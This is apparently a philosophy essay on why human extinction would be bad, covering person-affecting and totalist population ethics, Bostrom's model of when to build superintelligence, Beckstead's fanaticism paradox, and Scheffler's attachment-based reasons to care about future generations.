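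McMahan admits that he faces a dilemma. If our reason to create happy people is weak, our reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If it is strong, we ought to have children far more often than most of us would accept. The philosopher Richard Chappell responds to both halves by combining strong person-directed reasons to care about people who exist anyway with weaker impersonal reasons to bring good lives into existence. Resolving to have a child is no substitute for rescuing one who is drowning. But weak reasons can add up. If the 10^17 future lives in the earlier example were otherwise certain to exist, losing them would outweigh eight billion deaths unless each counted for less than about a twelve-millionth of an existing life.

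Chappell answers the worry about a duty to have children by comparing pregnancy with organ donation. The life of a patient with kidney failure is valuable, but nobody has to give up a kidney to save it, and forcing someone through a pregnancy would be worse than forcing them to donate. This explains why there is no duty to create a life when doing so demands so much of someone's body. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* argues that we do have a duty to create happy people if nothing else is at stake, but something else nearly always is for the person who would have to be pregnant.

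The hybrid view still needs a rate at which new happy lives can offset losses to existing people. Roberts asks whether creating twenty happy children could make up for letting one two-year-old's welfare fall from 10 to zero, and complains that defenders of such views tend not to give a number. Unless the weaker reasons to create happy lives have a limit, some number of new lives would outweigh the loss. Chappell can set that number very high, but extinction would also prevent a very large number of lives.

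### Speed or safety for people alive today

These disagreements have practical consequences. In 2003 Bostrom pointed out that, on a person-affecting view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. This would be a huge disaster, but comparable with poverty and disease. The stakes are much higher if some people already alive might live to enjoy the settlement of space, so he thought this view gives more weight to settling it quickly.

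Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If we must launch now or never, and launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone, then launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

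Bostrom's main model allows for waiting while safety improves. If superintelligence starts with a 50% risk of killing everyone and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of 9.4 years. The risk would then still be about 19%. Waiting another year would lower it by just under two percentage points, but about 2.5% of the people hoping to benefit would die during that year.

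A totalist would wait much longer. With the same safety progress, a billion years at stake and no other dangers, the trade-off in the previous section favours waiting about 170 years, until another year of work reduces the risk by only about one in a billion. If humanity also faced a 0.1% risk of extinction each year from other causes, the best delay would be about 38 years, leaving an AI risk of just under 1%. These figures are illustrative, not Bostrom's. Chappell's hybrid could easily support the same choice. Even if future lives get only 1% of full weight, 10^17 of them lasting 80 years each are worth some 7,000 times as much as 1,400 years of life for everyone now alive.

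Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy, and he leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. In reply to readers, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or that he endorses it all things considered, though he thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls this limitation a "deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis now and postponing the one that counts future people. He also objects that many people alive today care about future generations, and that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The charge of deniability seems a little harsh, since Bostrom states in his subtitle that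 the paper is about existing people. The objection that people care about future generations is stronger, because it applies even if only existing people matter. If they want humanity to continue, extinction deprives them of more than their remaining years. Samuel Scheffler has developed this idea into a rival account of why extinction would be bad.

### Any chance of infinite value

Beckstead's premises lead to a problem that he never found a way to avoid. If there is no limit to how good history can be, and we rank prospects by expected value, then any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any finite good. Beckstead called this problem fanaticism, and total utilitarians face it too.

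He showed how hard it is to avoid with a story about a deathbed. God gives you a ticket with a 99.99% chance of one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with ten happy years and a very slightly lower chance, then for one with a hundred years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by 10 and the chance of winning by 0.9999, and each looks like a good deal. After 100,000 swaps, your chance of surviving the night is about one in 22,000. (Beckstead wrote 10,000 swaps, but that would still leave a 37% chance.)

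Beckstead called it reckless to accept every swap. Refusing even one is timid, because you give up a vastly larger prize to avoid a minute extra risk. The only alternative is to give up transitivity, the principle that if one option beats a second, and the second beats a third, the first must also beat the third. You could then say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first.

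Recklessness leads to fanaticism in one more step. For any finite good, a reckless person prefers a tiny chance of some much larger finite good. An infinite good is better still, so they must also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite good to the original one. One could block this step by giving infinite outcomes a probability of exactly zero, but anyone that certain should be willing to bet their life savings for a penny that no such outcome will occur.

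Timidity requires an upper limit on value. Suppose 10 trillion happy years come close to the limit. A timid person must then prefer a coin toss between 10 trillion happy years and one hour of misery to a coin toss between 10^80 happy years and two hours of misery, because the extra hour of misery matters more than all the extra happy years. Accepting a limit also means repeating the leaders' mistake about the asteroid, because how close we are to the limit depends on how much good the distant past contained.

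Beckstead had no solution. He suggested that we keep using our inconsistent principles and apply them with good judgement, since no consistent set seemed to do better. He also thought that fanaticism might change little for now. If infinite value is possible, our distant descendants will be far better placed to achieve it, so helping humanity survive and flourish makes sense whether or not we accept fanaticism. But fanaticism might matter more later. A fanatical civilization that was almost certain it could never achieve infinite value would probably still devote nearly all its resources to the search instead of building an excellent finite world.

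Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of the value of uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive, so giving up total utilitarianism does not remove the problem. They also use the idea behind the asteroid case to argue for recklessness, since timid theories can make our choices depend in strange ways on remote times and places. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, defines "fanaticism", without appealing to infinite values, as the claim that for every good outcome, a tiny chance of some enormous good is better. He is not persuaded by the argument from remote times and places, because the general principle behind it is inconsistent with fanaticism.

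Much of the case for preventing extinction does not depend on such small probabilities. If humanity could cut a 10% risk of extinction to 5%, someone who would refuse the devil's later swaps could still value that reduction highly. The problem is more serious when a person's efforts have only a tiny chance of making a difference. It also affects Beckstead's estimate of 10 billion expected years, which depends on a one-in-10,000 chance.

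## Do our attachments explain extinction's badness better than lost welfare does?

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks we can explain why humanity's survival matters without first deciding which populations are better than others. In his view, our strongest reasons come from our attachments to what we already love and value, rather than from a duty to increase welfare.

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) asks you to imagine knowing that you will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He predicts that most of us would be dismayed. He expects few of us to dismiss the prospect because we won't be there to see it, or to try to add up the good and bad consequences, although the asteroid would end torture and oppression as well as love and joy. He infers that we care about more than our own experiences, and about more than getting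 the best consequences.

The second inference is weaker than the first. Hardly anyone adds up the suffering on hearing about an earthquake, but the suffering is surely what makes it bad. Scheffler allows in a footnote that we might be jumping to the conclusion that the bad consequences outweigh the good ones. He finds this implausible but doesn't argue against it.

He is more interested in what would happen to our activities. Cancer researchers work happily on cures that may not arrive until after they die. If the asteroid were coming, many would probably see little point in continuing. Their work depends on what Scheffler calls the collective afterlife, the survival of other people after one's own death. (He does not believe in the other kind.)

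Some of our dismay about the asteroid is for people we love, who would die early. In Scheffler's second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody has to die early, as in Sidgwick's example of universal celibacy. Nobody has given birth for more than 25 years, and humanity is slowly dying out. Scheffler still expects apathy and despair. He conjectures that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and care less about them. Even reading a novel or eating an excellent meal might be less rewarding, because we may think of a good life as part of a continuing human history. He thinks relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship would probably be an exception too.

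Scheffler thinks this reaction would be more than a mood. If someone offered the infertile world a drug that made people believe, falsely, that humanity would survive, we wouldn't think this as good as actual survival. So we seem to assume that the value of what we do depends on whether humanity really has a future. Scheffler admits that this assumption could be mistaken.

A more mundane explanation for the despair is that the last generation would have nobody to look after it in old age. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, points out that fear of this leads James's characters to hoard goods. Scheffler replies that we would still find infertility catastrophic if robots could care for everyone. This seems plausible, but like the rest of his conjecture, it is a guess about how people would react.

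### How much depends on future people?

Scheffler argues that we carry on despite knowing that everyone now alive will die, but that the prospect of nobody coming after us would devastate us. He concludes that, in this respect, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival.

Hiller shows that this doesn't follow. Someone crossing a desert has a dozen apples and a dozen oranges, and either dozen would keep them alive. They can lose the apples and survive, but if they then lose the oranges, they will die. The oranges were no more valuable than the apples, since the losses could have come in the opposite order. People in the infertile world likewise face two losses together, their own deaths and the absence of successors. A fairer test would ask whether we would give up future generations if everyone now alive could live for as long as humanity would otherwise have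 lasted. Hiller suspects that many people would.

This does less to undermine the claim that our activities depend on humanity's future, because we are going to die. The philosopher Mark Johnston, writing in the Boston Review, attacks that claim directly. Suppose a life can have value only if valuable lives come after it. Humanity will end someday, so the last generation's lives would have no value. Neither would the lives of the generation before them, and so on back to the first. Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme. He thinks conversation, dancing, raising children and helping people in distress are good now, whatever happens later.

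Scheffler claims only that many activities would lose value, which avoids this result. If the last generation's lives keep even half their value, there is no regress. But the more value they keep, the less this dependence can explain why extinction would be bad.

A totalist can also accept everything Scheffler says about the infertile world and count the despair there as lost welfare. Even if that despair ruined the life of everyone alive, the loss would be small compared with the loss of a billion-year future.

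### Four reasons to care

In a 2018 book, Scheffler developed these ideas into four kinds of reason to care about future generations, which Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, describe as follows:

- **Interest:** Many of the activities that make our lives worthwhile, such as medical research or keeping up a tradition, would lose their point if nobody came after us.
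- **Love:** We would be sad about the end of humanity even apart from our own projects, which shows that we care about humanity itself.
- **Valuation:** To value something is partly to want it to last, and art, traditions and human relationships would all disappear with us.
- **Reciprocity:** Future people depend on us for the conditions they will live in, and we depend on them for the value of much of what we do.

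Meijers and Wolters suspect that love is the most basic of the four, because we would hardly devote ourselves to projects that outlast us if we didn't already care about the people who will inherit them. They find it unclear how reciprocity gives us a reason that isn't a moral one.

Scheffler thinks that philosophers who appeal to beneficence, a general concern to increase welfare, underestimate our concern for future people because they overlook most of these reasons. He thinks they also misrepresent that concern, because we want something more specific than a large amount of future welfare. We want the chain of generations to continue and our successors to live in conditions where they can flourish.

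### Greaves's reply

The philosopher Hilary Greaves replied in 2019 that Scheffler had exaggerated his distance from utilitarianism. She considers three things his reasons might be.

These reasons might be prudential, meaning that I should want humanity to survive because my life will then go better. Greaves finds it somewhat grotesque to give that benefit much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler also rejects this reading, saying that we have an interest in future people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves answers that this reason of interest then adds nothing to whatever makes them matter. She also doubts that it is healthy to need future people in order to find one's life worthwhile.

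Appeals to love and valuation might instead describe the fact that we do care. Greaves agrees that reminding people that they care could be a good way to get them to act. As a justification, though, such an appeal only replaces "Why worry about future generations?" with "Why love humanity?", which is nearly the same question.

She thinks the most charitable reading of Scheffler is that he has described moral reasons. On this reading, we love humanity and take satisfaction in work that will outlast us because we are fairly decent and recognise that future people matter. But then his reasons rest on the same fact as the utilitarian's.

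Greaves also thinks Scheffler's objections to utilitarianism don't apply to it. He objects that it turns concern for the future into a matter of duty. She replies that the utilitarian account is mainly about axiology, or which outcomes are better. It holds that history will be enormously better if future people exist and flourish, and that we have some moral reason to bring about what is better. Whether we are obliged to do so is a separate question, and some utilitarians reject the idea of obligation altogether. Scheffler also objects that the account relies on sympathy as a motive. Greaves points out that although a few utilitarians have suggested this, most, including John Stuart Mill, had a richer view of human psychology. A utilitarian can be glad that people protect the future out of love or pride.

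### Can valuing something justify protecting it?

Greaves's three options leave out the one Scheffler seems to have in mind. He distinguishes valuing something from merely believing it is valuable. You can think your friend's life is worth no more than a stranger's and still have reasons to help her that don't apply to the stranger. Those reasons aren't selfish, they aren't just facts about your feelings, and they don't depend on her welfare counting for more. Scheffler thinks our attachment to humanity gives us reasons of this kind.

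However, an attachment can justify what we do only if its object deserves it. People have loved cruel traditions, and that was not a good reason to preserve them. Meijers and Wolters ask why we are right to value humanity, and doubt that Scheffler can answer without some moral commitment. He does accept that we also have weaker reasons, independent of our attachments, to protect future generations. Meijers and Wolters reply that in accepting this he already ranks a world in which humans flourish above one in which they don't, so he has a minimal axiology. But it need not be totalism, because the ranking may not depend on how many people there are.

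Scheffler therefore seems right that attachments give us reasons of their own, and Greaves seems right that something else has to support them. This matters most for people who lack the attachment. Scheffler says that by "we" he means himself and whoever shares his attitudes, and the survey by Coleman and colleagues suggests that many people don't share them. A totalist can tell these people that they are overlooking an enormous loss, while Scheffler has only the weaker reasons to show that they are mistaken.

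Meijers and Wolters also question how strong the attachment-based reasons are. Rich people might have non-moral reasons to want an end to global poverty, but these would be trivial beside the badness of poverty itself. On the other hand, if extinction would stop people now alive from leading worthwhile lives, protecting the future may be something we owe to one another. Scheffler's reasons also hold whether or not anyone solves the puzzles of population ethics that Parfit could not solve.

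### Humanity as something to preserve

The philosopher Johann Frick has an answer to Greaves's question about why we should love humanity. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response is to keep it in existence. This doesn't give us a reason to create as many happy people as possible. Similarly, someone who wants to save a dying language needn't want it to have as many speakers as possible. Frick can therefore agree with person-affecting theorists that we have no reason to create a person just because that person would be happy, and still oppose even a painless and voluntary extinction. But he needs to say how the value of humanity compares with the welfare of its members, or else his view might require us to preserve humanity even if nearly everyone would be wretched.

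In *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, Adams (1989) had earlier given Parfit a related answer. Parfit assumed that we can rank possible futures containing entirely different people as better or worse overall. Adams found this very questionable and proposed starting instead from a shared commitment to humanity's future as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". The project includes science, philosophy, the arts, particular cultural traditions, the search for a more just and peaceful society, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren.

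Much of this overlaps with Parfit's ideal goods, but Adams also cares how humanity achieves them. He compared humanity's future to a person's life, whose shape and connection with the past matter as well as the quality of each moment. He also thought that caring about the project is not morally optional, though he put off giving his reasons.

A totalist can accept all of these reasons as additional ones, and Bostrom does something like this in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argues that many theories of value give enormous importance to reducing existential risk, but he also cites Adams's proposal and suggests that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. Having these additional reasons is useful to anyone who isn't sure that totalism is true. It doesn't settle which reason explains most of extinction's badness, and the accounts support different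 options in some choices.

### Ten thousand years or a billion

Suppose humanity will die out either in 10,000 years or in a billion. If population size and quality of life stay constant, extinction in 10,000 years would lose 99.999% of the value of the longer future. For a totalist, that would be almost as bad as extinction tomorrow.

Scheffler doesn't discuss this choice, but he discusses a related example. In Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall*, the nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. We laugh because this is billions of years away. Scheffler says that to carry on, we need humanity to survive for a healthy and indefinitely long period after our deaths. He gives no figure, but 10,000 years is about 400 generations, which would presumably be enough to make cancer research worthwhile. If so, the reasons of interest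 hardly favour the billion years. Johnston thinks that self-regarding reasons might not reach beyond the next few generations, so we would still need impersonal benevolence to protect humanity in the long run.

Love of humanity extends our concern further into the future. Scheffler's later work supports continuing the chain of generations indefinitely, so he would probably prefer the billion years, but we can't tell from his work by how much. He suggests that very remote extinction leaves us unmoved because we don't know how to think about such lengths of time, and he isn't sure that this is a reason to be unmoved. A totalist can reply that arithmetic helps in exactly such cases.

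Adams and Frick would presumably also choose the longer future, though this is an inference. Adams described the quests for knowledge as potentially endless. He suggested that once enough people are alive, adding more at the same level of wellbeing makes the world no better, but this applies to the number of people alive at one time, not to how long humanity lasts. Neither account implies that humanity lasting a billion years would be 100,000 times as good as its lasting 10,000 years.

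Lost welfare explains more in this case. People alive 10,000 years from now would have projects and attachments too, and extinction would devastate them as much as the infertile world would devastate us. Our attachments give us little reason to take their catastrophe as seriously as ours, unless we add that their lives matter just as much.

### Equally happy successors

Suppose humans become infertile and, as the last of them die, non-human beings take their place. The newcomers are as numerous and as happy as our descendants would have been, and they last as long. On totalism, the only loss is whatever distress the last humans feel, and if the newcomers were slightly happier, the replacement would probably be an improvement. Beckstead uses "humanity" to include any valuable successors we might have, so he would not call this extinction in the sense that concerns him. He need not think the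 two futures equally good, though, because his premises leave open what makes a period valuable.

Scheffler considers almost this case in a footnote. He thinks a new species of persons might console us somewhat, depending on what they were like and how their history related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good to us as our own survival. He says it matters to us that human beings survive, even though their values will change in ways we can't predict and wouldn't always welcome. He also came to endorse the philosopher G. A. Cohen's view that we have some reason to regret the destruction of a valuable thing even when something more valuable replaces it.

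The other verdicts are inferences. If humanity has final value, as Frick believes, replacing it with something equally valuable does not preserve it. Adams might accept successors who took up our sciences and traditions, because they would continue the project, but he would have much less reason to accept strangers who knew nothing about us.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* predicts that most readers will think non-human civilisations worse than ones that originate with humans. A totalist can explain this preference as partiality, like a parent's for their own child, which may be reasonable even if the other outcome is no worse. This explanation works well against Scheffler, whose reasons depend on our attachments, but less well against Adams, who thought that even beings from another planet would owe the human project respect if they understood it.

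But partiality towards our own species is hard to combine with a preference for the billion-year future. Mammal species typically last about a million years, so whoever is alive in a billion years is very unlikely to be biologically human. Anyone who wants that future is therefore accepting successors of some kind. Adams can still say that gradual descent preserves a continuity that sudden replacement would break. For a totalist, that continuity matters only if it affects how well the successors live.
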